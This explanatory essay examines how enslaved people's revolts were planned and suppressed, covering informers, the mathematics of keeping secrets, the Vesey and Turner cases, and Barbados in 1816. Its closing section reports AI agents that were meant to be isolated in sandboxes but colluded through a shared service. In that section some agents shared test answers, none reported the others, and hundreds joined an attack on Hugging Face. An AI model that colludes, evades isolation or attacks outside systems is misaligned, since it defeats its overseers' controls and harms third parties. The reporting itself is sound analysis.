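On the night of 7 April 1760, Easter Monday, about a hundred enslaved people attacked a fort at Port Maria on Jamaica's north coast. They killed the sentry, took muskets and gunpowder, and marched from plantation to plantation to gather recruits. Their leader, Tacky, had reportedly been a chief in Africa. The colony sent troops, militia and Maroons against them, and within about a week a Maroon marksman named Davy shot Tacky dead.

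A larger revolt began on 25 May, Whit Sunday, at the other end of the island. More than a thousand people joined it, and one of its leaders was Apongo, whom his enslavers called Wager. Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer in the area, wrote in his diary that Apongo had been a prince in Africa before he was captured while hunting and sold. The rebels built a fortified camp in the hills and drove off the first militia company that attacked it. Smaller groups fought on until late 1761. The rebels killed about sixty white people. More than five hundred Black people died in the fighting, by execution or by suicide, and the authorities deported about five hundred more.

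Gold Coast people also had signals that others did not recognize. Edward Long, a planter who published a history of Jamaica in 1774, describes a wooden sword with a red feather in its handle, found in Kingston, which Coromantees knew as a call to war. Long believed that nearly all the Coromantees on the island had known of the plan, but he wanted the colony to import fewer of them, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Historians still disagree about whether the risings followed one plan. The two main risings were seven weeks apart, so people in the west could have acted on news from the north coast.

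A shared background helped the rebels to recruit, swear oaths and fight as a unit. Many Maroons also had Gold Coast ancestors and Akan names, but they fought for the colony because treaties made in 1739 and 1740 guaranteed their freedom in return for such help. Military skill also explains much of what the rebels achieved. Mixing people of different origins would have done little to limit that skill, since an experienced soldier could teach people from elsewhere to fight.

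### Why planters seldom kept people apart

Jamaica's planters could have bought fewer people from the Gold Coast, but many thought these captives were the best workers and paid extra for them. Christopher Codrington, governor of the Leeward Islands, wrote in 1701 that Coromantees were "all born Heroes". After another revolt in Jamaica in 1765, legislators proposed a higher import tax on captives from the Gold Coast, but the bill failed.

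Planters elsewhere also bought whoever suited them or happened to arrive. About 70% of the captives who landed in South Carolina in the second half of the 1730s came from Angola, so two of these arrivals chosen at random had about an even chance of both being from there (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). A colonist described the Stono rebels, who rose in 1739, as Angolan.

Even careful mixing worked less well on land than at sea, because captives on a ship could not contact speakers of their language outside it. On a plantation of 200 people from eight equal language groups, each person would share a language with only 24 others. But if a hundred nearby plantations were mixed the same way, each group would have 2,500 members across them. Anyone who could get to a market or a funeral might find people who spoke their language and could carry a message back to their own plantations.

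Many Africans could also speak more than one language before they were enslaved. Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man, wrote in his 1789 autobiography that he learned two or three languages while slave traders took him to the coast. Some historians doubt that he was born in Africa, but his description fits a region where people often traded with neighbours who spoke other languages. In the colonies, people of different origins soon developed common languages, and their children grew up speaking them. Jamaica's creole drew most of its words from English, and Saint-Domingue's from French. Slaveholders had little choice but to allow these languages, because they had to give orders that everyone could follow.

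People born in Africa and people born in the colonies could then plan together. According to the judges, a man from the Gold Coast named Court led the 1736 plot in Antigua with Tomboy, a carpenter born on the island. Many leaders of the 1791 revolt in Saint-Domingue were drivers and coachmen born in the colony, while most of the enslaved population had been born in Africa. By the 1816 revolt in Barbados, more than nine in ten enslaved people there had been born on the island.

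By the 1830s almost all enslaved people in the United States had been born there and spoke English, apart from some French speakers in Louisiana, yet large revolts were very rare. Differences of language cannot explain this. Some other control or condition must have been the main reason revolts were rare in the nineteenth-century South, and it may have been important earlier too.

In Bahia, divisions between groups lasted longer because ships kept bringing new captives. The Count of Arcos, who governed the province in the 1810s, allowed African drum dances. He argued that the dances reminded people of each nation of their hostility to the others, and that banning them would encourage Africans to unite. Africans still revolted several times during and after his rule, but their revolts remained divided by origin. In 1835, most of the rebels were Nagôs, and Black people born in Brazil stayed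 out. This is some of the best evidence that divisions limited how far a revolt could spread. But a common origin did not guarantee secrecy. Guilhermina de Souza and Sabina da Cruz, whose warning reached the authorities the night before the 1835 revolt, were both Nagôs.

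## Informers and the fear of betrayal

Passes, assembly bans and laws against writing were meant to stop enslaved people from exchanging plans. Slaveholders who relied on informers could let people talk, because anyone who described a plan had to wonder who would repeat it. A patrol could watch only one road at a time, while an informer could sit in a workshop, a prayer meeting or a friend's kitchen. Planners could never be sure that there was no informer, so they had to take precautions even when there was none. Their fear was justified, because people who had heard of Gabriel's plot in 1800 and of the Bahia revolt in 1835 warned the authorities.

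### How slaveholders encouraged people to inform

The most valuable reward for informers was freedom. In the early 1820s a man named Joe, who had escaped slavery and killed a planter, led a camp of runaways near South Carolina's Santee River. Other runaways found the camp, so many enslaved people must have known roughly where it was. Militia searches and an official bounty still failed to uncover it. Then an enslaved man named Royal led the authorities there and acted as a decoy to draw the rebels out. *Power and Confession* (Spady 2011) reports that the legislature freed him.

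Legislators also made it easy to convict people on an informer's word. South Carolina's Negro Act of 1740, *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*, allowed enslaved people to testify against one another without an oath, to prevent "the concealment of crimes" (section XIII). Section XIV allowed the same evidence against free Black people. Section XVII set the death penalty for anyone who tried to raise a revolt and for all accomplices. A court that condemned several people at once had to execute at least one "for example".

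These clauses gave prisoners a strong reason to accuse one another. Suppose two men have planned a revolt and the authorities arrest both with little evidence. If neither talks, both may live. If one talks, the court can spare him and use his testimony to hang the other. A man who doubts that his friend will stay silent therefore has a reason to talk first, even if he would much rather they both kept quiet.

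Slaveholders punished many people who had no part in a plot, which gave bystanders a reason to get a plot stopped. But exposing a plot also led to mass arrests, and an informer's own friends could be among the people hanged, which weakened that reason.

### The arithmetic of a secret

If n people know of a plan and each independently informs with probability p, the chance that it stays secret is (1 − p)^n.

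| Chance that each person informs | 6 people know | 70 people know | 500 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| 1% | 94% | 49% | under 1% |
| 5% | 74% | 3% | practically zero |

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to inform, that each person decides independently, and that the authorities act on the first report. In fact, some people were much more likely to inform than others. One person with a 50% chance of informing endangers a plan as much as 69 people with a 1% chance each. People's decisions were also linked. If members of a family or a church tend to stay silent together, the formula overstates the risk. If everyone made the same decision, as copies of one AI model might, telling 500 people would be no riskier than telling one.

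Planners could lower the chance that any one recruit would inform by choosing recruits carefully and binding them with oaths. But recruiters had to reveal something of the plan to everyone they approached, including those who refused. Suppose that half of those approached refuse, and that each refuser has a 5% chance of informing while each recruit has a 1% chance. A plot with 100 recruits then also has 100 refusers, and its chance of staying secret is about 0.2%, compared with 37% if only the recruits could inform.

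Planners could also shorten the wait between telling people and acting. If the 1% is a monthly risk, four people who keep a secret for six months face about the same total risk as a hundred people who keep it for a week. The about 200 delegates who met in Saint-Domingue in August 1791 had to keep their plan secret for only eight days, but prisoners still revealed it before the revolt began.

### Charleston, 1822

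Denmark Vesey was a free Black carpenter in his fifties who had bought his freedom after winning a lottery. According to the court that condemned him, he and his lieutenants recruited enslaved people in Charleston and on nearby plantations to seize the city's weapons, burn the town, kill the white residents and sail to Haiti. One witness spoke of a list with 9,000 names.

*An Account of the Late Intended Insurrection* (1822), by Charleston's mayor, James Hamilton, gives the authorities' version of how they learned of the plot. On Saturday 25 May, an enslaved man named William Paul began talking near the fish market to Peter Prioleau, whom he hardly knew. Paul told him that many people had resolved to free themselves, and offered to take him to a man who kept a list of names. Prioleau left at once, afraid that someone had seen them together and would suspect him if Paul got into trouble. A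 free Black friend urged Prioleau to tell his owner, and on 30 May Prioleau repeated the conversation to the city council.

Officials locked Paul in solitary confinement. He named two men, Mingo Harth and Peter Poyas, who treated the charge so lightly that the officials let them go and had Black spies watch them. After a week alone and in fear of execution, Paul described an extensive plot to massacre the white residents on the second Sunday in June, which was 9 June. That day passed quietly. The officials could not confirm his story for several days and began to doubt it.

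On 14 June they received a second report. Rolla Bennett, whom the governor of South Carolina held in slavery, had tried to recruit his friend Joe LaRoche. LaRoche brought him to George Wilson, who led the Methodist study group all three belonged to. Wilson wept and begged them to have nothing to do with the plan. He then persuaded LaRoche to go with him to Wilson's owner, and reported that a revolt would begin at midnight on Sunday 16 June.

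Bennett's wife had previously been married to LaRoche, and the two men still ate together. Bennett had confided in people he was close to, which should have lowered the risk of betrayal, but Wilson put his faith above their friendship. Spady concludes that people usually informed more out of loyalty, fear and affection than for the promise of freedom. The legislature still bought Prioleau's and Wilson's freedom and gave each of them a yearly pension of fifty dollars.

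On the night of 16 June troops and patrols surrounded the town, and nobody revolted. Officials eventually arrested 131 people. The city's courts had 35 of them hanged, including Vesey, and banished 37 or 38 more. White Charlestonians destroyed the African Methodist church to which Vesey and many of the others had belonged. The legislature ordered Black sailors jailed while in port and required every free Black man to have a white guardian.

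The formula casts doubt on the largest numbers in the testimony. One witness dated the first talk of a rising to Christmas 1821, five months before Prioleau's report. A secret known to 9,000 people has an even chance of lasting only if each person's chance of informing is about 1 in 13,000. South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Vesey, Denmark* accepts that the plot was real but gives a more believable account of its size. It says the leaders were waiting until mid-July, when they planned to strike, to recruit thousands, because Vesey expected others to "fall in behind fast enough".

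### Did the court invent the plot?

In 2001 the historian Michael Johnson argued that Vesey had not plotted a revolt and that white officials had manufactured the plot from the words of terrified prisoners. Richard Wade had raised similar doubts in 1964, but Johnson went further by comparing the court's published report with its handwritten records. He found that the judges had made thousands of changes to the testimony, making it smoother and more damning. They had also left out the not-guilty pleas that 45 men entered in July.

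Johnson then found that six prisoners supplied more than 90% of the July evidence, and that three of them, Monday Gell, Charles Drayton and Perault Strohecker, supplied about three-quarters. The court had sentenced Gell and Drayton to hang on 12 July. It put them in a cell together, postponed their executions a week at a time while they testified, and finally banished them. Of the 35 men hanged, 24 had given no testimony. Officials never found the stockpile of weapons that witnesses described. The messenger Vesey supposedly sent to call in the plantation workers testified that he had never set out.

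Johnson argued that Black Charlestonians had met in Gell's workshop to read newspapers and talk about Haiti and emancipation. In his account, they hated slavery and said so, and the court treated their talk as a plan. Some powerful men objected to the trials at the time. The Nation's *Denmark Vesey* quotes Governor Thomas Bennett's description of the testimony as "the offspring of treachery or revenge, and the hope of immunity". Bennett had a personal interest, however, because the court hanged three men from his household.

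Several historians rejected Johnson's conclusion. Egerton (2002), in *Forgetting Denmark Vesey; Or, Oliver Stone Meets Richard Wade*, replied to the charge that the only conspiracy was the magistrates' own. According to *Foreshadowing Vesey*, Egerton and Robert Paquette stress that some men confessed after the court had convicted them. A condemned man could still hope for mercy, as Gell did, so these confessions were made under some pressure. But Rolla Bennett admitted his part to a minister and was still hanged.

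Paquette (2002), in *Jacobins of the Lowcountry*, looked for evidence outside the courtroom. A free Black man who had worked in Vesey's shop later gave an account that broadly matched the official one. Letters by a Charleston churchwoman describe Vesey urging enslaved churchgoers to join the plot because white people had restricted their worship. Even Governor Bennett and his brother-in-law, Supreme Court justice William Johnson, believed there had been some kind of plot, though a much smaller one. Witnesses had also mentioned a rumour that the legislature had freed the slaves and that local white people were hiding it. Paquette points out that similar rumours set off real revolts elsewhere, including in Saint-Domingue and Demerara.

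Much of this evidence still came from people who had talked to the prisoners or read about the trials. Paquette repeats a magistrate's remark that innocent servants came forward to accuse themselves because they wanted to be martyrs. If the magistrate was right, a confession in Charleston that summer was poor proof of guilt, whether a judge or a minister heard it.

Spady accepts much of Johnson's criticism, which he calls "often devastatingly unassailable", but applies Johnson's standards to the earliest reports. Nobody had arrested Wilson or LaRoche. LaRoche put himself in danger by admitting he had considered joining. The governor's lawyer defended Rolla Bennett and called four witnesses, but none of them knew of a grudge that could have led LaRoche to lie. The governor came to believe Bennett was guilty.

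Hamilton's account weakens this argument a little. The day before Wilson informed, his owner told him of rumours of a revolt and ordered him to hide nothing, so Wilson may have been under more pressure than Spady allows. Even so, it is hard to see why he and LaRoche would have invented a story about a close friend. Bennett probably did try to recruit LaRoche for a rising, and he is unlikely to have been planning it alone. But the reports from Wilson and LaRoche are little help in judging how many people had joined, and they cannot justify the July hangings, which rested mainly on the word of prisoners trying to stay alive.

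### Southampton County, 1831

Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher and self-declared prophet in Southampton County, Virginia, took an eclipse of the sun on 12 February 1831 as a sign from God to begin a revolt. He confided in only the four men he trusted most, Hark, Henry, Nelson and Sam. *Nat Turner's Revolt* points out that any of them could have betrayed the secret, but none did in the six months that followed. They discussed and rejected many plans. They agreed to strike on 4 July, but postponed the revolt because Turner was ill.

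On Sunday 21 August the plotters met in a field to eat, drink and bring in a few more men. Six or seven people knew of the plan by then, according to Richmond Whig's *Southampton Insurrection*, a letter from an unnamed man who had followed the trials. He describes Turner taking the men aside one at a time. When one of them objected, Turner explained that he had told so few because others had often tried similar things and told several people, and "it always leaked out". He wanted the killing to be the first news of the revolt. *Nat Turner's Revolt* argues that Hark gave this explanation, to his brother-in-law Jack, but agrees that the plotters had considered a larger conspiracy and rejected it.

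Court evidence also suggests that the group was small. The Richmond Enquirer's *The Southampton Tragedy* mentions only one witness whose testimony pointed to a wider agreement. Telling so few people made betrayal much less likely. Even if each of six people had a 10% chance of informing, the secret would have a 53% chance of holding (0.9^6), so the fact that it held does not show that Turner's friends were unusually loyal.

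However, secrecy also weakened the revolt. The plotters started that night without guns, killed the first family with axes and took weapons from the houses they attacked. They were counting on recruits along the way, but the *Whig*'s correspondent thought that they gained fewer than a dozen useful men, and that the leaders had to guard many of the others to stop them from leaving. He may have understated the number, because he wanted to reassure white readers. But people who first heard of the revolt when armed men arrived at the door had little time to decide whether it could succeed.

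The rebels killed 57 white people, many of them women and children, before militia and volunteers crushed the revolt. The rebels never reached Jerusalem, the county seat, where they could have found more weapons. The Library of Virginia's *Nat Turner's Rebellion* reports that white vigilantes then killed dozens of enslaved people and drove out hundreds of free Black people. *The Nat Turner “Slave Revolt” Trials* (Linder, 2020) puts the number of Black deaths at more than 200. The courts sentenced 21 people to hang, including Turner, who hid until 30 October. Officials had whipped his wife to make her hand over his papers.

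Virginia's legislators responded by debating whether to end slavery gradually, but they decided against it and passed new restrictions on enslaved and free Black people. A textbook page from Macmillan describes similar laws across the South between the 1820s and the 1840s. Most states stopped owners from freeing people and banned meetings of more than three Black people without a white person present. Most also refused to let free Black residents return once they had left the state.

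### False alarms

If Michael Johnson is right about Charleston, the system for uncovering plots produced a false one. Even if he is only partly right, officials hanged people for a plot they had not joined. Informers and prisoners could have reasons to make false reports, such as a grudge, the hope of a reward or the wish to escape execution.

False reports become more likely as the number of possible informers grows, just as betrayals do. Suppose a town has 10,000 people who could inform, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a false report in any given year. The town then has a 63% chance of at least one false report that year. If real plots are much rarer than false reports, most alarms will be false even though almost everyone is honest.

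People died because of such alarms. A few weeks after Turner's revolt, two newspapers in Raleigh, North Carolina, reported that enslaved people in two of the state's counties had risen too. No such revolt had happened, but by the time the papers corrected the story, white people had killed a number of innocent Black people, according to NC Anchor. The *Whig*'s correspondent had heard of a case near Norfolk in which a Black preacher supposedly asked a crowd of 500 to raise their hands if they supported him, and all but two did. One of those two identified a man who had been there, and a court sentenced that man to death. The correspondent found it absurd that anyone would organize a revolt this way.

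Historians often cannot tell a false alarm from a real plot that officials stopped in time. In 1816 a planter's trusted servant reported a plot by fifteen or twenty people in Camden, South Carolina. All the accused said they were innocent, and Paquette, who maintains that Vesey's plot was real, concedes that one could argue the Camden plot was imaginary. Doubtful plots still led to new laws. When Hugh Drysdale arrived to govern Virginia in 1722, he found the jail full of accused plotters. According to Colonial Williamsburg, he thought their plan foolish and impracticable, and expected its only result to be harsher laws.

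False alarms also weakened informing as a deterrent. The threat of betrayal discourages plotting only if people who stay out of plots are safer than those who join. When a frightened prisoner could name anybody, an innocent person might hang too. That risk may have led some people to accuse others before being accused themselves, and convinced some that they had little to lose by rebelling.

### Did informers prevent revolts?

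Informers usually exposed plots that had already formed. Any plots they prevented were ones that people never began to plan because they feared betrayal. Such fear seldom leaves evidence, but the remark at Turner's last meeting shows that men determined to revolt had considered a large conspiracy and decided against it because they expected someone to talk. Their fear of informers kept the plot small, which is why nobody betrayed it. Less determined people may have given up before telling anyone, although historians cannot know how many.

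In the American South, a small plot had little chance of winning because white people could quickly gather a larger force. The fear of informers therefore helped slaveholders there even when nobody informed, since rebels who kept their numbers down to stay secret were easier to defeat. Exposure mattered less where the rebels were strong. In Saint-Domingue, prisoners began to reveal the plan six days before the main revolt, but the colonists still could not stop it.

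## Force, numbers and terrain as rival explanations

If strength decided whether a betrayed plan could still succeed, it may also explain why people in many places seldom rebelled. Enslaved people in Virginia could see how many armed white men lived around them, and they might not have joined a revolt even if they had been free to travel, meet and read. In that case, slaveholders' guns and numbers prevented revolts, and their laws on communication added little.

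### Genovese's conditions

Eugene Genovese made the best-known version of this argument in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979). He thought that enslaved people in the nineteenth-century South never accepted slavery but came to see revolt as suicidal, so they concentrated on surviving as a people. He cites Josiah Henson, who had escaped from slavery. When the abolitionist Charles Remond wanted to encourage slave revolts in 1858, Henson answered that he would do everything he could to keep three or four thousand of his people from dying in a hopeless cause. Pass laws and informers no longer constrained Henson, who objected because he thought the rebels would lose.

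Genovese listed eight conditions that made large revolts more likely. Six are fairly easy to compare across countries, and the table compares them for the American South, Jamaica and Saint-Domingue. The other two were hunger or economic distress, and a society that left room for independent Black leaders. Much of the detail on the South and Jamaica comes from Genovese and from the historian Winthrop Jordan's 1980 review of his book in The New York Review of Books. The ratio for Saint-Domingue uses the colony's 1789 count of about 465,000 enslaved people and 31,000 white people.

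| Condition | American South, 1860 | Jamaica, late 1700s | Saint-Domingue, about 1790 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people for each white person | About 0.5 | About 10 | About 15 |
| Size of estates | Nearly half of enslaved people lived in groups of twenty or fewer | Often 100 to 200 people; many sugar estates had 500 | Often 100 to 200 people |
| Owners | Most lived on their plantations | Many lived in Britain | Many lived in France |
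| Birthplace of enslaved people | Almost all born in America | Mostly Africa | Mostly Africa |
| Rulers | Largely united until the Civil War | Often at war with France or Spain | Split by the French Revolution and by conflict between white owners and owners of mixed descent |
| Refuge nearby | A few large swamps | Mountains | Mountains and a Spanish border |

All six conditions favored revolt more in the two Caribbean colonies than in the South. This makes the list persuasive, but also makes it impossible to tell from these three cases which condition mattered most. Genovese did not rank the conditions, and he warned that no model could do more than suggest probabilities.

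Several of Genovese's conditions concern communication as much as force. A person on an estate of 200 could sound out 199 others without a pass, while a person on a farm of ten could sound out only nine. Owners who lived overseas could not overhear these conversations. Genovese wrote that large estates made revolts easier to organize. The rarity of revolts in the South therefore does not show that people there were free to plan one and chose not to.

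Jordan found that the list does not explain why the coast and islands of South Carolina and Georgia had only one major revolt in nearly two hundred years, at Stono in 1739. Enslaved people there outnumbered white people by about nine to one and spoke their own language, Gullah. Plantations were large by Southern standards, and many owners stayed away for months.

Genovese would probably answer that local numbers mattered less than the forces nearby. White people were the majority in the South as a whole, so militias from other districts could help, and the federal army could support them. In 1811, US troops reached Louisiana's German Coast only after the militia had restored order, but Genovese thought enslaved people must have noticed how fast the troops came. This explanation works less well for the colonial period, when there was no federal army and white Carolinians were a minority in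 their own colony. The laws on travel and meetings may have helped then, although Jamaica had similar laws and far more revolts.

### Barbados from 1692 to 1816

Barbados, where both colonies' laws began, is a better test of whether force or law kept the peace. Between the plot of 1692 and the revolt of 1816, officials there reported only one plot, a small one in Bridgetown in 1701. Williams (2022), in *Anticipating Freedom*, calls the 1816 revolt the only large-scale one in the island's history.

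Rebels in Barbados had almost nowhere to hide. The African Institution, an antislavery society in London, wrote after the revolt that the parishes where it began had "no mountains, no fastnesses, no forest", so soldiers could cross them in any direction. The militia had between 3,200 and 3,350 men, or seven to eight per square kilometre on an island of 440 square kilometres, and there was also a garrison of regular troops. Enslaved people outnumbered white people by 4.8 to one, about half the ratio in Jamaica.

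The island also had a strict slave code, which the planters refused to reform but do not seem to have enforced strictly, at least in later years. *The Slave-Drivers' War* (Beckles 1985) quotes the speaker of the island's assembly, who admitted that the slave laws were a disgrace but called them largely "dead letters". Planters boasted that most enslaved people could travel widely, and one plantation manager said that owners often let them hold dances on Saturday and Sunday evenings. These men wanted to persuade London that they were kind masters, so they probably exaggerated. But the organizers of the 1816 revolt traveled between parishes and met at a dance, which suggests that planters did enforce the rules loosely.

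If people could travel and meet for decades without rebelling, force explains the lack of revolts better than the code does. But force cannot explain everything, because the island was just as flat in 1675 and 1692, when people did plot. Enslaved people had a smaller numerical advantage then, about two to one in 1680. That advantage grew during the eighteenth century, yet the plots stopped. Planters may have enforced the code more strictly early in that century, since they dated their own leniency only from about 1750.

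### What changed by 1816

The terrain and the militia in Barbados were no better for rebels in 1816 than before, but the news from abroad had changed. Haiti was now independent, and Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1815 abolitionists in London proposed a Registry Bill, which would have required colonies to list every enslaved person so that planters could not hide smuggled captives. The Barbados assembly rejected the proposal in November.

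The planters complained loudly that the bill was a step toward emancipation, and enslaved people heard them. Nanny Grigg, a house servant at the Simmons plantation, read local and English newspapers and told others what was in them. Ben James, who could also read, went to Bridgetown on Saturdays and came back with news of the abolitionists. Cain Davis, a free man of colour, told people on several plantations that the abolitionist William Wilberforce had tried to free them and that the planters were blocking him.

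The belief was false, but it could have changed how people judged their chances. If London had already granted freedom, the planters might have to fight without the king's soldiers. *From Rebellion to Revolution* describes a similar rumour before a revolt on Tortola in 1790. Besides the rumour, Jamaica's rebels of 1831 had economic grievances and could regard white missionaries as allies, according to *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (1968).

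Most of the evidence about the rumours in Barbados comes from an assembly committee that wanted to blame Wilberforce, and some of the witnesses were prisoners facing execution. Colonel John Best, a planter who had fought the rebels and sat on the committee at first, rejected its view that a few leaders had deluded everyone else. He thought the rebels wanted to become masters of the island. Rumours were not enough to start a revolt. A Jamaican newspaper linked the bill behind the Barbados rumours to emancipation, but enslaved people in Jamaica did not rise in 1816, although they had mountains to retreat to and made up a larger majority of the population than in Barbados.

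The organizers used their jobs to reach other plantations. At least 14 of the 22 whom Beckles lists were drivers. Jackey, the head driver at Simmons, called the leaders together and sent messages through a man named John. The revolt is named after Bussa, an African-born driver at the Bayleys plantation, although Beckles found no firm evidence that he was its main leader. The leaders made their final plans at a dance on Good Friday.

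The rebels planned to set fires across the island and then attack. But the first fires broke out on the evening of Easter Sunday, 14 April, three days before the date the governor believed they had chosen. He blamed a drunken rebel for the early start. The militia and regular troops put down the revolt within three days. The rebels killed one white militiaman and two soldiers of a Black regiment. By September the governor had counted 144 executions, and an anonymous writer put the total number of Black deaths at nearly a thousand.

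The Barbados revolt counts against the simplest version of the objection, that people did not rebel where revolt was hopeless. The African Institution thought an attempt had less hope of success there than in any other British colony, yet people rebelled. Captives on slave ships also revolted, although they rarely won lasting freedom. Perhaps hope mattered more than the real odds, but this is hard to test because historians usually learn what people hoped for only after a revolt.

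### Flight during the American Civil War

South Carolina's legislators created a patrol in 1704 because they feared that an enemy attack would draw white men away and that their absence could set off a revolt, according to History News Network's *The Prehistory of the Slave Patrol*, an extract from a 2026 book by Gautham Rao. They evidently did not trust passes to keep the peace unless armed men stayed behind.

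During the Civil War of 1861 to 1865, the Confederate states kept their laws on passes, meetings and reading, while hundreds of thousands of white men left for the army and Union troops moved into much of the South. In May 1861 three enslaved men reached Union-held Fort Monroe in Virginia, and the commander refused to hand them back. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), Du Bois describes more people arriving with each Union advance, from northern Virginia to the South Carolina coast, the Mississippi Valley and New Orleans.

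More than half a million people fled the plantations, and about 150,000 of them took up arms for the Union, according to figures from the historian Steven Hahn in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine. The South had nearly four million enslaved people, so about one in eight fled. Many of the others lived in places that Union troops reached late or not at all.

The change was especially clear on the coast that had puzzled Jordan. He writes that many people ran away there only after federal forces invaded. In June 1863 Harriet Tubman helped Black Union soldiers raid plantations along the Combahee River in South Carolina, and more than 700 people left with them. Enslaved people had been the majority there for generations, under similar laws, but had been unable to leave until Union gunboats came up the river.

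#### Was it a rebellion?

Du Bois called the flight a general strike. He argued that enslaved workers helped to decide the war by taking their labour away from Confederate planters and giving it to the Union army. Hahn went further in a 2009 interview with HistoryNet, calling the war "the greatest slave rebellion in modern history". *Steven Hahn Gets It* (Levin, 2009) quotes an essay in which Hahn points out that slaveholders at the time wrote of "insurrections" and "mutinies", and that the Confederacy treated Black Union soldiers as slaves in revolt.

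Hahn is right that slaveholders saw the flight as resistance, but their choice of words is weak evidence that it was a revolt, because calling Black soldiers rebels gave the Confederacy a legal excuse to execute them. Hahn also admits that most historians reject his description and that the war had "no big bloody uprising, like in Haiti".

A more serious objection is that running away needed much less coordination than a revolt. A family that heard of Union troops ten miles away had to find a route and avoid patrols, but it did not need people on other plantations to move at the same hour. Those who ran also depended on an army they did not control. Hahn notes that Union camps at first sent many people back, so running was risky until Union policy changed. The 150,000 who enlisted did fight together on a shared plan, but their officers drew it up.

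The flight was mass resistance, but it tells us more about what kept people on plantations than about what kept them from plotting. Even on that question, the war was not a clean test of force against law, because white men had to enforce the laws, and patrols thinned as those men left for the army. Confederate legislators recognized the danger in October 1862, when they exempted one white man from military service on each plantation with at least twenty enslaved people. The war shows that the written laws could not hold people in place once an army offered them refuge, but we do not know how many would have fled if the patrols had stayed at full strength.

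The flight of enslaved people to the Union army also shows that the laws had not cut them off from news. To run at the right time, they had to know where the army was and whether it would take them in, and hundreds of thousands found out.

### Why force needed time

Many historians would reply that force and limits on communication worked together. Imagine a district with a militia of 500 men and a hundred plantations, each with fifty enslaved people able to fight. With the same people and guns in the district, the militia outnumbers the rebels ten to one if one plantation rises alone, but the rebels outnumber the militia ten to one if all hundred rise on the same night. Slaveholders could therefore tolerate some communication as long as they kept plantations from acting together before the militia arrived.

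Delay was especially dangerous for people who stayed near the plantations. Genovese points out that Maroons could retreat, survive a defeat and learn from their mistakes, while leaders of slave revolts usually had to stake everything "on a single stroke". If the other plantations did not join at once, the leaders seldom got a second chance.

In Barbados the rebels had most of a night before any troops set out against them. The fires began at about half past eight, and the news took at least five hours to reach Bridgetown, fifteen miles away. The first militia detachment left at five in the morning and the regular troops at about ten. But the rising had not spread to the whole island, and the governor thought it was "more partial" than it would have been because it had started early. Beckles estimates that about 3,900 rebels faced about 4,000 militiamen and soldiers, though his own percentages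 give closer to 3,600 rebels. On either figure, the rebels had no numerical advantage in the field, even though enslaved people outnumbered the white population almost five to one.

The organizers had already got past the rules on travel and meetings when the early start ruined their timing, so no law caused this failure. Better timing might not have saved them, since few of them had muskets. At Bayleys, 150 soldiers defeated an estimated 400 rebels. Britain could also send more troops by sea, as it did after a revolt in Grenada in 1795. Restoring control there required 5,000 extra soldiers and took until the end of 1797, according to Gloucestershire County Council.

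Coordination could change the outcome most where enslaved people were a large majority and their rulers could not quickly get help. Saint-Domingue met both conditions in 1791, and the delegates' meeting there led to uprisings on many plantations within days. In most of the American South, even a perfectly timed revolt would have faced a better-armed white majority, so limits on communication could add little to an already strong deterrent. Those limits mattered most in the Caribbean, but people there organized large revolts in spite of them, which weakens the case that the limits prevented revolts.

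The South Carolina coast is the most likely exception. Rebels there had enough people to win locally, but only if they acted together before outside help reached the slaveholders. Thomas Wentworth Higginson, a white Union colonel who commanded formerly enslaved men from this coast, asked them why they had not revolted. In a passage Genovese quotes, he reports that they had "no knowledge, no money, no arms, no drill, no organization", and above all no confidence in one another, because they believed that somebody always betrayed a revolt.

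## AI agents that communicated although they were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together for several days, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. None of them reported the others to a human, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, researchers revealed that other OpenAI agents had shared answers on a public website that spring.

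### Why developers run many copies and keep them apart

Companies run many copies of a model to divide up a large job or to finish many separate tasks quickly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both uses. For some tasks, OpenAI lets an agent delegate parts of the work to other agents and exchange messages with them. In most training and testing, however, each agent is supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that separates it from other agents and outside systems.

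Sandboxes protect outside systems from an agent's mistakes. Keeping agents from sharing answers is also needed for test scores to measure what each agent can do alone.

Developers fear collusion because agents that pool their discoveries and computing power can do things that none of them could do alone. Agents can also pick up aims from one another. Companies use AI models to check other models' work, and a checker is of little use if it colludes with them. Researchers have measured collusion in laboratory experiments, but nobody planned the incidents of 2026.

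### How the agents found each other

The fullest account of the July incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete this way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, so agents did not have to be identical to collude.

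The agents communicated through a shared service that they needed for their work, much as plantations needed boatmen who could travel. Agents had used it this way before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking others for it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff found that agents in a test were using the service as a message board, but decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

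Agents were communicating again within a day. Erasing the messages had not changed the research model, which had learned in training to look for other agents. OpenAI believes this habit grew out of authorized teamwork. Copies that had learned to cooperate through the official tool sometimes cooperated without it, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent asked for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. The agent did not know that other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

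Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed little explanation because they shared so much context, as copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. This similarity could also explain why agents started two boards independently, since copies that reason alike are likely to find the same focal points.

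The agents most involved were those with tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These tasks made up 22% of the test (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Organizers, assignments and recruiters

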